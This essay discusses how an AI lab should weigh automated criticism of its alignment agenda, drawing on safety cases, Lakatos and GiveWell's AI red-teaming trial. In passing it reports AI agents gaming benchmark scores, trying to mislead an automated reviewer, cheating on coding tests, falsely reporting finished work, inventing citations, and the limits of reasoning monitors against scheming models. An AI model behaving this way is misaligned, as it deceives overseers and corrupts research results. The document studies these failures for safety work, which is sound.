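# How an AI lab should decide whether to change its alignment research agenda when an AI system criticises it

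## What an alignment agenda is and why AI criticism of it needs a decision procedure

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. The companies that build the most capable systems, known as labs, employ researchers to do this work. A lab's alignment agenda is its plan for which research to pursue, in what order of priority, and with which people. Labs have begun to use AI systems to do research, and these systems can also criticise the agenda. The lab must then decide whether to change it. This is hard because often nobody can check whether the criticism is right, and both changing a sound agenda and keeping a flawed one have serious consequences.

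### Alignment, agenda, decomposition and critic

In Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of the company's goals, alignment means that its Claude models do not autonomously cause harm and that they consistently follow the company's constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from Claude. Failures of alignment can be quite ordinary. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) lists ten kinds, including sycophancy, in which a model gives way to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth, and deception, in which a model under pressure states something it knows to be false.

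The Roadmap also gives an example of part of an agenda, an alignment goal that Anthropic retired on 19 October 2026 and moved to its archive, *Previous goals*. Anthropic had undertaken to check a sample of its training data against the constitution and to assess Claude's behaviour systematically, partly through interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It also planned to test those assessments on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. A complete agenda would add who does each piece of work and why the pieces together are enough. Anthropic retired the goal because the check of training data had found nothing that existing reviews were not already catching, and because it wanted more time to consider which alignment goals are most effective. This is an example of a lab publicly revising its agenda based on its own results. Anthropic's explanation does not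 mention criticism from an AI.

The reasoning that the pieces together are enough rests on a decomposition, a division of the alignment problem into sub-problems whose solutions should jointly solve the whole. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) contains a short one. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and the system here is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The proposed remedy is to train the agent through debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The argument then needs four claims to hold:

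1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Good play in that game implies that the agent is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become significantly less honest once it is in use.
4. The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

A sceptic can attack this by denying one of the four claims, for example by arguing that a skilful debater may win without being honest. A sceptic can also accept all four and argue that they leave out some danger. The second objection is more fundamental, because further work on the four claims would not answer it.

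An automated critic is an AI system asked to find faults in a research plan, a result or a safety assessment. An objection is one specific claim by the critic that a stated part of the agenda is wrong, missing or unsupported. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, AI agents proposed training methods and described each in a short paper, and a separate AI monitor acted as a simple critic by comparing the paper with the code. It rejected the method if the code did something materially different, or if the paper left out a detail that a reader would need to repeat the run. The monitor applied a fixed rule to two documents that anyone could open, but a critic of an agenda has no such rule and may object that the lab is studying the wrong failures altogether.

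### How much of the research AI systems already do

Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme, published four months apart in 2026, give the clearest picture of how far alignment research is automated. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, concerns weak-to-strong supervision: how to train a capable model when the only available teacher is a less capable one. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more able than themselves. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Let w be the weak teacher's score on a test, s the strong student's score after learning from that teacher, and c the score the student would reach after training on correct answers. Then

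PGR = (s − w) / (c − w).

In a hypothetical example where the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

In the study, two human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and access to a shared forum, then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed the ideas, ran the experiments and chose what to try next. The comparison favours the agents, because they put in far more hours and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked.

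The agents' methods varied in how well they worked on new tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding tasks that the agents had not used to discover it. The second best did well on mathematics (0.75) but worsened performance on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, they found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic attributes this partly to using a simple scoring method and testing only one idea.

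The agents also gamed the score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), the technical account of the same study, describes agents that extracted correct test answers by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not foreseen the agents' tricks, and they disqualified the entries they caught. Anthropic stresses that it had picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, with one objective measure of success.

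Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, judged in his newsletter *Import AI 454* that proposing research directions was the only meaningful contribution people still made. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without those starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

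The August study by Chen and colleagues tested the human contribution more directly. For each of the ten alignment failures studied, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score on three to five public benchmarks, which are standard tests of that failure. The score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. A further check disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

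For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held under Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated adversarial conversations.

Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, wrote 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues rightly decline to treat this as a direct contest. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

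They then started 30 runs from the human ideas, one idea per run, and compared them with 30 runs where the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed similarly. Giving five parallel agents five different human ideas did not help either. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on this kind of problem. The result does not show that human ideas are useless, because every run began with a survey of the existing literature, and an agent that started from a human idea could drop it after a fair trial.

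This is hard to reconcile with the April finding that distinct starting points helped a great deal. The April agents were given vague directions, whereas the August agents were given detailed proposals, used a newer model and could draw on the survey. Wen and colleagues also noticed during development that agents made much less progress with specific ideas Claude had written in advance than with vague directions. Perhaps loosely encouraging variety helps and providing a detailed plan does not, but neither study isolates the cause.

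The blog version of the August study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The arXiv version omits "reliably" from its title and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better. Chen and colleagues warn that benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that the results may not carry over to research that lacks such measures. They also report 39 attempts at cheating among 1,601 proposed methods. In eight of the 39, the agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a plan that the rules forbade.

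Another experiment went beyond small models. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model than itself. The trained model scored 65% on the Petri audit, which covered only the same ten failures. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

In the August design, people supplied the list of failures and the tests for each before any agent started. The agents found good ways to meet these fixed targets, but an alignment agenda has to choose the targets. Chen and colleagues name unknown or rare failures as a limitation, since an agent has nothing to improve against where no benchmark exists. Success at closing a benchmark gap is therefore weak evidence that an AI system is right when it says a lab has chosen the wrong targets.

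### Why an objection is hard to mark right or wrong

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they cannot say exactly how. Others are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement about the output is systematically flawed. Asking more people does not help much if they share the same bias.

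Bowkis and colleagues list "steering a body of research" among the important hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. This includes judging whether particular directions are worth pursuing, whether the research as a whole is broad enough, and how to divide resources between directions, which fairly describes what an agenda does. Suppose a critic objects that a lab spends too much on interpretability and too little on tests for sabotage, and the head of research replies that interpretability will pay off later. No measurement available today would show which of them is right. Agreement among colleagues is also weak evidence, because human judgement on this task has systematic flaws. Bowkis and colleagues write about AI-generated research in general, so the extension to AI criticism of an agenda is an argument without experimental support.

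Parts of an objection can still be clear-cut. In one of their examples, a research agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being evaluated. If a critic points this out, a person can check by opening the folder. The objection becomes fuzzy when the critic goes on to conclude that the whole line of evaluation is unsound and the lab should move its staff elsewhere.

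A persuasive critic makes this worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves those they are least likely to catch. If the argument holds for research papers, it should hold for objections too, and a second AI system may well share the first one's errors. As evidence, Bowkis and colleagues cite that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, falsely reported having finished in 29% of samples. They grant that people can currently catch many such errors fairly easily.

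Most sciences can tolerate poor individual judgement because later work corrects it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks the safe feedback loops this kind of correction needs. A lab cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to do harm just to see whether it does. It has to combine indirect evidence into an overall safety assessment, its judgement of how likely the model is to be safe. If that assessment is too optimistic, the lab may deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake. A wrong priority in a research agenda may therefore cause no visible failure until it causes a serious one.

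The argument is strongest for systems that people can no longer evaluate well. With present models the loop is partly intact. They misbehave in minor ways, researchers see it, and some of the misbehaviour in the August agents responded to treatment within days. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, but they question whether methods that work on those models will keep working on models beyond human level.

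Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) is more hopeful. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" research by whether a metric improved. They judge "normal science" by whether an experiment was well designed and whether the hypothesis fits the data, and they have a fairly good record of doing so. They evaluate "conceptual" research almost entirely by thinking and arguing, and their record with it is poor. Carlsmith classes a large share of alignment research as normal science, and he expects AI systems that can do this empirical work to help with the rest by testing the methods people use to evaluate it. For example, researchers could plant mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure whether AI assistance helps those people find them.

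Carlsmith's optimism applies only indirectly to agendas. He counts overall strategies as conceptual research, and he says conceptual work is useful for setting priorities between empirical projects. Most objections to an agenda would therefore fall in the category where he trusts evaluation least. He offers labs a way to find out how good their judges and critics are on problems with known answers.

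The main disagreement is over whether that knowledge transfers to problems without known answers. Carlsmith would study how AI systems generalise from easy problems to harder ones that people can still check, and extrapolate from the results. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that nobody can directly measure how well a system generalises to a task if nobody can evaluate its performance on that task. They nevertheless propose similar experiments, including tests on completed research projects that a model has never seen, so the two sides differ more about how much such tests would prove than about whether to run them. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong is more pessimistic than either. The reader points out that work on AI capabilities ultimately has objective tests such as revenue, while alignment work has only human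 judgement, which may be faulty, and suspects that no amount of effort would remove this difference.

### Two errors and no published procedure

A lab can err by ignoring a sound objection or by acting on an unsound one. In the first case, the flaw stays in the agenda, and every later result that depends on it carries the flaw into the overall safety assessment. In the second, the lab takes people off good work and may move them back after an objection to the change. Even a well-judged change takes resources from other work. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic moved a deadline on one of its security projects from 15 May to 30 September to free resources for another security goal.

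A lab could avoid ever acting on an unsound objection by rejecting all objections, or avoid ever ignoring a sound one by accepting them all, but keeping both errors rare is difficult. Cheap criticism makes it harder. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one of their agents at roughly $4 an hour, against $150 an hour for the researchers they paid. If critics cost about as much as those agents, a lab can produce objections far faster than its staff can weigh them. Without settled rules, the staff would then answer whichever objections are the most recent, the most persuasive or the least inconvenient.

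No lab appears to have published a full procedure for deciding whether to change its alignment agenda when an AI system criticises it, though one may exist internally. Some labs have not published an agenda. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, for example, listed OpenAI's public alignment agenda at that time as "None". Anthropic's Roadmap comes with a dated log of changes and a promise to try to avoid making goals less ambitious simply because the company cannot carry them out. Anthropic does not specify there who may act on an AI system's objection or how much evidence a change would need.

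## Write the agenda down so that an objection can change it

A critic cannot object to a part of an agenda that nobody has stated. If the agenda is only a list of projects, a critic may call one of them weak, and the head of research may reply with a reason that nobody had written down before. There will usually be another such reason when the first one fails. A lab that wants objections to be capable of changing its agenda therefore has to write down, before it runs the critic, what it is claiming and what would count against it. The record needs five things:

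1. each sub-problem, with the claim that the lab hopes to establish by solving it
2. the claim that the sub-problems together suffice
3. the assumptions on which each sub-problem rests
4. the assumptions that several sub-problems share
5. the finding that would make the lab drop each assumption, or the sub-problem along with it

The model for such a record comes from safety engineering. The evidence for it comes from engineered systems, so judgements about how well it suits a research plan rest largely on argument.

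### Claims, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case is an argument from evidence that a system has some property. The most common kind is the safety case. Makers of autonomous vehicles and medical devices use these cases to justify their systems to regulators. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines the parts. A claim asserts something about the system, such as "The train is safe". Evidence is a test result or other document that establishes a relevant fact. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence and smaller claims to the larger claim, and a side claim further justifies that rule. A defeater is a doubt about any of these.

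*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) asks engineers to search for defeaters and record them, to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports one's existing view. It also asks for deductively valid reasoning wherever possible, so that if the smaller claims are all true, the larger one must be true. A critic who doubts the larger claim then has to dispute one of the smaller ones.

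An objection becomes a defeater when the lab enters it against a particular claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives an example from a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks, in which a defeater challenges the evidence that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. The developer must refute the defeater, mitigate the problem, or perhaps rework the case and keep the defeater as a residual doubt. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), engineers may add claims to the case in response to one defeater, add evidence in response to another, and judge a third not applicable.

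*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) presents a standard form for recording a defeater, based on 46 papers. The form records which claim the defeater affects, who or what raised it, why it matters, and what it assumes. It also has fields for the defeater's current status, the events that should prompt another look, and the risk that remains after any remedy. The paper reports that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". On the form, the objector is asked to describe how the failure would happen, which should be especially useful with an AI critic that can produce vague objections with almost no effort.

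One of their own cards concerns a drone that avoids other aircraft by combining radar, a camera and radio signals. The safety argument assumed that the sensors would make up for each other's mistakes. According to the card, when the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them amplifies the errors they share. The proposed remedy restricts the camera's angle to the sun, but not every airframe allows this, so the card stays open with a residual risk. An alignment agenda can have the same fault if methods meant to back each other up all depend on the same thing.

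AI systems can already write defeaters. Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, report initial results in which language models found both known and unforeseen defeaters for two systems. But a safety case for an engineered system gives a critic more definite claims to attack than most research plans do.

The number of answered defeaters is a poor measure of how sound a case is. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to write confidence as x|y, where x is the number of defeaters resolved and y is the total. The notation doesn't specify how much each resolved defeater should add to confidence. A lab that had answered 90 trivial objections and left one fatal objection unanswered would score 90|91. Gohar and colleagues use the term "defeater hacking" for choosing or omitting defeaters to make a case look robust, and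 they accept that their cards do not remove the risk. A lab could do this unintentionally if its AI critic can generate many objections with little effort.

### A record before and after an objection

Suppose a lab divides its alignment work into three sub-problems. The first is overseeing tasks too hard for people to check unaided. The second is auditing the model with a probe, a small program trained to recognise patterns in the model's internal activity. The third is monitoring the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. The lab's record might begin as follows.

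| Entry | Claim | Assumption | Finding that would make the lab drop the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseeing hard tasks | Human judges with AI help can tell sound answers from unsound ones | Reading the model's written working helps judges find its mistakes | Judges who see the working catch no more planted mistakes than judges who do not |
| Auditing model internals | The probe can tell when the model is being deceptive | The examples used to train the probe have correct labels | The probe misses deception in models that researchers have trained to deceive |
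| Monitoring written reasoning | A second model can spot harmful plans by reading the first model's reasoning | A model must write out a harmful plan in order to carry it out | A model completes a planted harmful task and its reasoning shows no sign of it |
| All three together | At least one method will catch a dangerous model | The methods fail for different reasons | Blank |

An automated critic then objects that all three sub-problems assume that the model's written reasoning reflects what it computes. This is obvious for monitoring but harder to see for auditing. The lab's researchers decided which training examples were deceptive by reading the model's reasoning, so if that reasoning was misleading, the probe learned from wrong labels. Oversight depends on the assumption only partly. A judge can check a mathematical proof line by line, however the model arrived at it. But when the model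 recommends one experiment over another, the judge relies on the written reasoning to see why.

After the lab has entered the objection, the record changes in these places.

| Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shared assumption | None | The model's written reasoning reflects what it computes |
| Finding that would make the lab drop it | None | Researchers add a hint that changes the model's answers, and its reasoning seldom mentions the hint |
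| Overseeing hard tasks | No link to the other methods | Depends on the shared assumption where judges cannot check each step for themselves |
| Auditing model internals | No link to the other methods | Depends on the shared assumption through the labels |
| Monitoring written reasoning | No link to the other methods | Depends on the shared assumption entirely |
| All three together | The methods fail for different reasons | Open defeater: a single fault could disable all three |
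| Source of the defeater | None | Automated critic, with its model version and instructions |
| When to look again | None | Whenever the lab changes how it trains the model's reasoning |

The critic's claim is that the three methods share the assumption, not that the written reasoning is misleading, so its objection can be correct even if the assumption is true. The lab can check whether the methods share it by reading its own protocols, perhaps in an afternoon. Testing whether the assumption is true takes experiments, and the answer may differ for the next model. Bowkis and colleagues note that current models often state misaligned intentions in their reasoning, which is one reason people can catch them.

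The objection most weakens the claim that the three methods together are enough. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, in which an AI agent produces ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). All ten papers may rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, in which case they are not ten independent reasons for confidence.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose each paper has a probability e of being misleading for reasons of its own. If the papers are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is e¹⁰. Now suppose that the shared theory is wrong with probability q, and that all ten papers mislead if it is. The probability becomes

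q + (1 − q)e¹⁰,

which can never be lower than q. With illustrative values of e = 0.3 and q = 0.05, the independent calculation gives about six in a million and the corrected one gives about one in twenty. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly change the second figure, whereas a test of the theory itself could.

A lab should not expect its list of shared assumptions to be complete. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of results can be dependent even when every pair of them is independent, and that a new capability in the next model can make many results fail at once. They suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks from safety-case practice, which are diagrams that link uncertain claims by their probabilities. A critic can help by proposing links that the people who wrote the record overlooked.

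### How far the method fits a research plan

Engineers usually have test results for a finished system, but a research plan is about results that nobody has yet, so some of its evidence entries may be blank. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, has an example. One of its claims is that the main obstacle to successful training is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this claim "mostly a hunch" and leave its evidence box blank. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong alignment argument from the sketch.

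In a plan, an evidence entry names the result the lab hopes to obtain. A critic may doubt that the lab will obtain it, or argue that it would not support the claim even if the lab did. The lab can examine the second objection before running the experiment, and this is probably where assurance cases are most useful to a research plan.

They are less useful for judging whether solving all the sub-problems would be enough. A deductive argument needs a complete list of the ways to fail, and nobody has such a list for AI systems that do not yet exist. For one of their claims, Buhl and colleagues fill this gap by adding a claim that no further problems exist, which they would support with enough red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find faults). But if all the red-teamers have the same blind spot, their finding nothing is weak evidence that no problems remain.

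Assurance cases also have no natural place for priorities. Even if a probe can detect deception, work on probes may be a poor use of ten researchers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says in a May 2025 post about its alignment agenda that the most useful research depends on what others are doing. The record therefore needs a reason for each priority, such as "no other group is working on this", which a critic can challenge by naming a group that is.

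Some good reasons are also hard to write down. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their own method could fail because research taste and plans may be hard to defend deductively. A lab that demanded a full argument for every choice would favour projects that are easy to argue for. It would do better to let researchers record hunches and label them as such. In its 2024 discussion of safety cases, UK AISI was unsure how much structure is appropriate, and it expected the crucial details to rest on scientific debate about experiments.

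*Assurance 2.0* counts an argument as valid once its authors have resolved every defeater, and requires them to explicitly accept any that remain. A lab cannot hold a research agenda to this standard, because an agenda with no open defeaters would leave little to research. UK AISI uses safety cases to find the gaps that need research. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the institute's alignment team breaks broad safety claims into sub-problems that different people can work on in parallel.

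### Four levels of revision

Once an objection is in the record, the lab can respond at four levels of revision, from the shallowest to the deepest. In the running example they would be:

1. **An experiment.** The lab relabels the probe's training examples, using models that researchers have trained to deceive, so that the labels no longer depend on written reasoning.
2. **A sub-problem's priority.** The lab moves staff from monitoring written reasoning to auditing internals.
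3. **The decomposition.** The lab adds a fourth sub-problem, making written reasoning accurate, or replaces one of the three with a method that does not use written reasoning at all.
4. **The agenda's goal.** The lab stops trying to show that its model is honest and tries instead to limit the harm that a dishonest model could do.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos gave a reason to begin with the shallow levels in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). He argued that scientists work within research programmes, each with a hard core of central assumptions that its members have decided not to give up. The programme also has a protective belt of other assumptions, which they adjust when an observation does not fit. For example, when nineteenth-century astronomers saw Uranus stray from the path that Newton's laws predicted, they kept the laws and gave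 up the assumption that they knew all the planets. In 1846 they found Neptune close to its predicted position.

In an alignment agenda, the goal and the decomposition form the core, and the experiments and priorities form the belt. Most objections should change the belt first, because a disappointing result usually has several possible explanations in the belt, and changes to an experiment take little work and are easy to reverse. A lab that redesigned its decomposition after every objection would never finish the work that could show whether the decomposition was any good.

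The danger is that the core is then never tested. Mercury's orbit also departed from the predictions, and astronomers tried the same remedy, searching for decades for an unseen planet they named Vulcan. When the search began, the case for Vulcan looked much like the case for Neptune, but there was no such planet. The error was in Newton's theory of gravity, and Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915.

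Lakatos judged adjustments to a research programme by whether they led to new predictions that turned out to be true. He called a programme degenerating if its members only explained away failures after the event. A lab can apply this by recording a prediction with each change to the belt. If mistaken labels were the probe's only problem, it should detect deception after the relabelling in models whose written reasoning looks innocent. If it does, the decomposition has passed a real test. If it does not, and the lab responds with another explanation that predicts nothing, the trouble is probably deeper. In the meantime, the defeater against the claim that the three methods suffice should stay open, because relabelling the examples has not yet resolved it.

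Lakatos did not say when to give up on a degenerating programme, and he accepted that a scientist could rationally stay with one. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit the standard gives no practical guidance. The objection is stronger for a lab than for astronomers. They could leave the Mercury problem unsolved for more than half a century, but a lab may release a stronger model within months. A lab should therefore depart from Lakatos and write down conditions for dropping the core as well. It might, for instance, commit to reviewing the decomposition if the predictions from two successive repairs turn out to be wrong.

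### What published agendas state

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* does a good job of recording changes after they are made, in a dated log. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, adds a duty to explain them. Under version 3.4, in force from July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must address changes to the Roadmap and any goals the company missed. The policy describes the goals as public aims on which Anthropic will grade itself, not as hard commitments.

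The Roadmap is weaker on setting conditions in advance for changing or ending the work. Anthropic gave the alignment goal it retired in October 2026 a target date, and stated high confidence for most of the assessment work and moderate confidence for the parts using interpretability. It also said that it might test its alignment arguments differently if its Risk Reports depended on something other than audits. But it did not name any assumption behind the goal that would make the work worthless if false, or any result that would end it.

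Anthropic's check of its training data found nothing new, and outsiders could better judge the decision to stop running it routinely if Anthropic had written down beforehand what such a result would mean. The goal had limited the check to serious inconsistencies with the constitution that Claude itself could detect. Finding none could mean that the data was sound or that Claude could not see its faults. Redundancy is a sensible reason to stop running the check routinely, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. Employees may have more information, because the public Roadmap is redacted.

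One of Anthropic's security projects came closer to having a condition for revision. In May 2026 Anthropic was considering whether to run key work on isolated computer networks and doubted that this would be feasible within one or two years. It set a first phase to estimate costs and timelines, promised to decide on next steps within two weeks of completing it, and warned that the findings might lead it to lower the project's priority. It did not say which costs would be too high. In October it reported that it had built a prototype and planned to put some systems into isolated environments soon.

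UK AISI's alignment agenda states its assumptions much more fully. The institute does not sell AI models, so it has less to lose by publishing its doubts. It plans to turn proposed alignment methods into safety case sketches with visible gaps that other researchers can fill. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues numbers its defeaters and shows one of them threatening two separate entries, the kind of link the hypothetical lab had missed. The May 2025 post says that, on current theory, debate training will not produce even approximate honesty, because a dishonest debater can make a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find. UK AISI hopes that a new form of debate will solve this.

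The new form adds the assumption that small changes in the probabilities fed into a debate do not alter the result. Where this assumption fails, the method gives no answer. Buhl and colleagues say the method would not be very useful if this happened for a large fraction of the relevant questions. This is almost a condition for dropping the method, but they do not say how large the fraction must be.

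UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists questions that experiments must answer before anyone can rely on these arguments, including whether debate measurably improves performance and whether training reliably reaches the state the theory requires. UK AISI expects to broaden its work as it finds promising alternatives. The agenda does not say which answers would make the institute abandon debate or its initial focus on honesty.

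## Run the critique and sort the objections

Once the agenda is on record, the lab can run an automated critic against it. Someone then has to read the output and pick out the few objections that deserve more work. The best-documented case of an organisation doing this to its own research priorities comes from outside AI. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to global health programmes, guided by its own estimates of how much good each dollar does. In 2025 it asked AI models to look for flaws in those estimates.

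### GiveWell's trial

GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes the trial, which ran from May to September and covered six grant areas. For each area, staff had an AI research tool summarise the academic literature in 15 to 20 pages. They then gave a model this summary, GiveWell's published report on the area, and internal documents such as transcripts of calls with experts. They prompted the model to draft 20 to 30 critiques without filtering them, check whether the report already dealt with each one, estimate how much each would affect cost-effectiveness, and keep the best 15. Staff tried models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found OpenAI's ChatGPT 5 Pro the most consistently useful. Researchers who knew each area then read the output and chose the critiques worth investigating.

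| Grant area | Critiques | Worth investigating | New to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | at least 15, from three runs | 3 | 0 |
| Bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

GiveWell estimated that about 15% of the critiques were useful, meaning only that they were worth investigating. Most of the others either would not have affected its conclusions or were based on misunderstandings of its work. Staff had already thought of 11 of the 17 critiques in the table, but these were missing from the documents the model read. GiveWell reasonably takes these 11 as a sign that AI can catch real problems, although it learned nothing new from them.

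The most important of the six new critiques was about malnutrition programmes. These programmes weigh children on admission, when they are at their thinnest, and again on discharge. Some of the children would have gained weight without treatment, so the comparison makes treatment look more effective than it is. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate and began looking for other ways to model the effect, but it did not expect AI criticism to cause major changes to its grants.

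The process took about 75 minutes of human time per area, of which 15 went on preparation and 60 on reading. If T is the human time, n the number of critiques and u the share that are useful, each useful critique costs

T / (n × u).

If 75 minutes of work produces 15 critiques and 15% are useful, each useful critique takes about 33 minutes (75 / 2.25). By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that the useful share had risen to about 30%, which would reduce the time to about 17 minutes. GiveWell had not systematically retested this, and in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum it called the improvement "not enough to change our research workflows". Counting only new critiques, the six areas produced six in 450 minutes, or one every 75 minutes. These figures exclude the time needed to investigate a critique afterwards.

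A reader of the post asked whether researchers would have learned more by spending the same time reading the literature. Brendan Phillips, a GiveWell researcher, replied that they had not rigorously compared the two. His impression was that AI criticism was worth the time for subjects GiveWell had studied little, such as syphilis, but not for bed nets, which it had studied for years. He also found AI criticism weak on malaria vaccines, where there was less published research. An alignment agenda may be poorly suited to AI criticism for both reasons, since the lab's staff know it well and much of the relevant literature is new. If so, an AI critic would be most useful on sub-problems that the lab has neglected but other researchers have studied.

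The models also invented evidence. One critique cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that do not appear to exist to argue that free chlorine dispensers might discourage officials from building piped water systems. GiveWell still considered the concern plausible and planned to look into it. A lab should likewise check an objection separately from the evidence offered for it, because the objection may be right even if the evidence is false.

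An outside developer argues in *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* that GiveWell's pipeline was at fault. In his alternative, one AI agent splits the subject into narrow questions, and other agents investigate one question each, using a note of what GiveWell already adjusts for. Further agents check every citation, run GiveWell's spreadsheet to see how far each critique would move the result, and debate the remaining critiques. On water chlorination, 28 of 31 critiques survived, with no invented citations, and the run cost about $30.

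The roughly 90% is the share of critiques that passed the pipeline's own AI checks, whereas GiveWell's 15% is based on its staff's judgment, so the two figures are not comparable. The developer admits that his checks may be too lenient. He also used a different model and had GiveWell's published AI critiques to work from. Phillips has since said that GiveWell built its own multi-agent system and that it performs better than the first, but he gave no figures.

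### Setting up the critic

A controlled test gives a better idea of how much the pipeline matters. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and ran twelve AI review systems on them. One was Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers. With a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, it found 29% of the errors in astrophysics and 34% in machine learning. With detailed instructions, it found 61% and 73%.

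The longest instructions did not always work best. With a concise prompt instead of the detailed 978-line one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on astrophysics (69% against 61%) and slightly worse on machine learning (76% against 81%).

The choice of model mattered just as much. With the one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. The developer who blamed GiveWell's pipeline was right that pipelines matter, but wrong to assume any decent model would have done as well.

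A lab should also make important checks compulsory. Claude Code could fetch the papers that an article cited, but never did. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, had to retrieve them, and found 47% of citation errors in astrophysics papers, compared with 27% for Claude Code with the same instructions. The advantage disappeared on machine learning papers, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature in training. A critic of an alignment agenda will not have learned the lab's internal protocols in training, so the lab should require it to open the relevant protocol before it objects to an experiment.

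The critic needs the written record of claims and assumptions, the protocols behind them, and the results so far, including failed experiments. GiveWell's models often criticised data or methods that GiveWell did not use. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) gives another reason to include results. It uses more than 2,600 records of machine learning experiments to test how well models predict the effects of untried changes. Knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting improved the models' rankings, and could help more than switching models or allowing more reasoning.

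The lab should withhold the details of unreleased tests from the critic, or share them only with a critic whose transcripts it never trains on. If the critic's files later enter a model's training data, that model might learn how the lab intends to test it.

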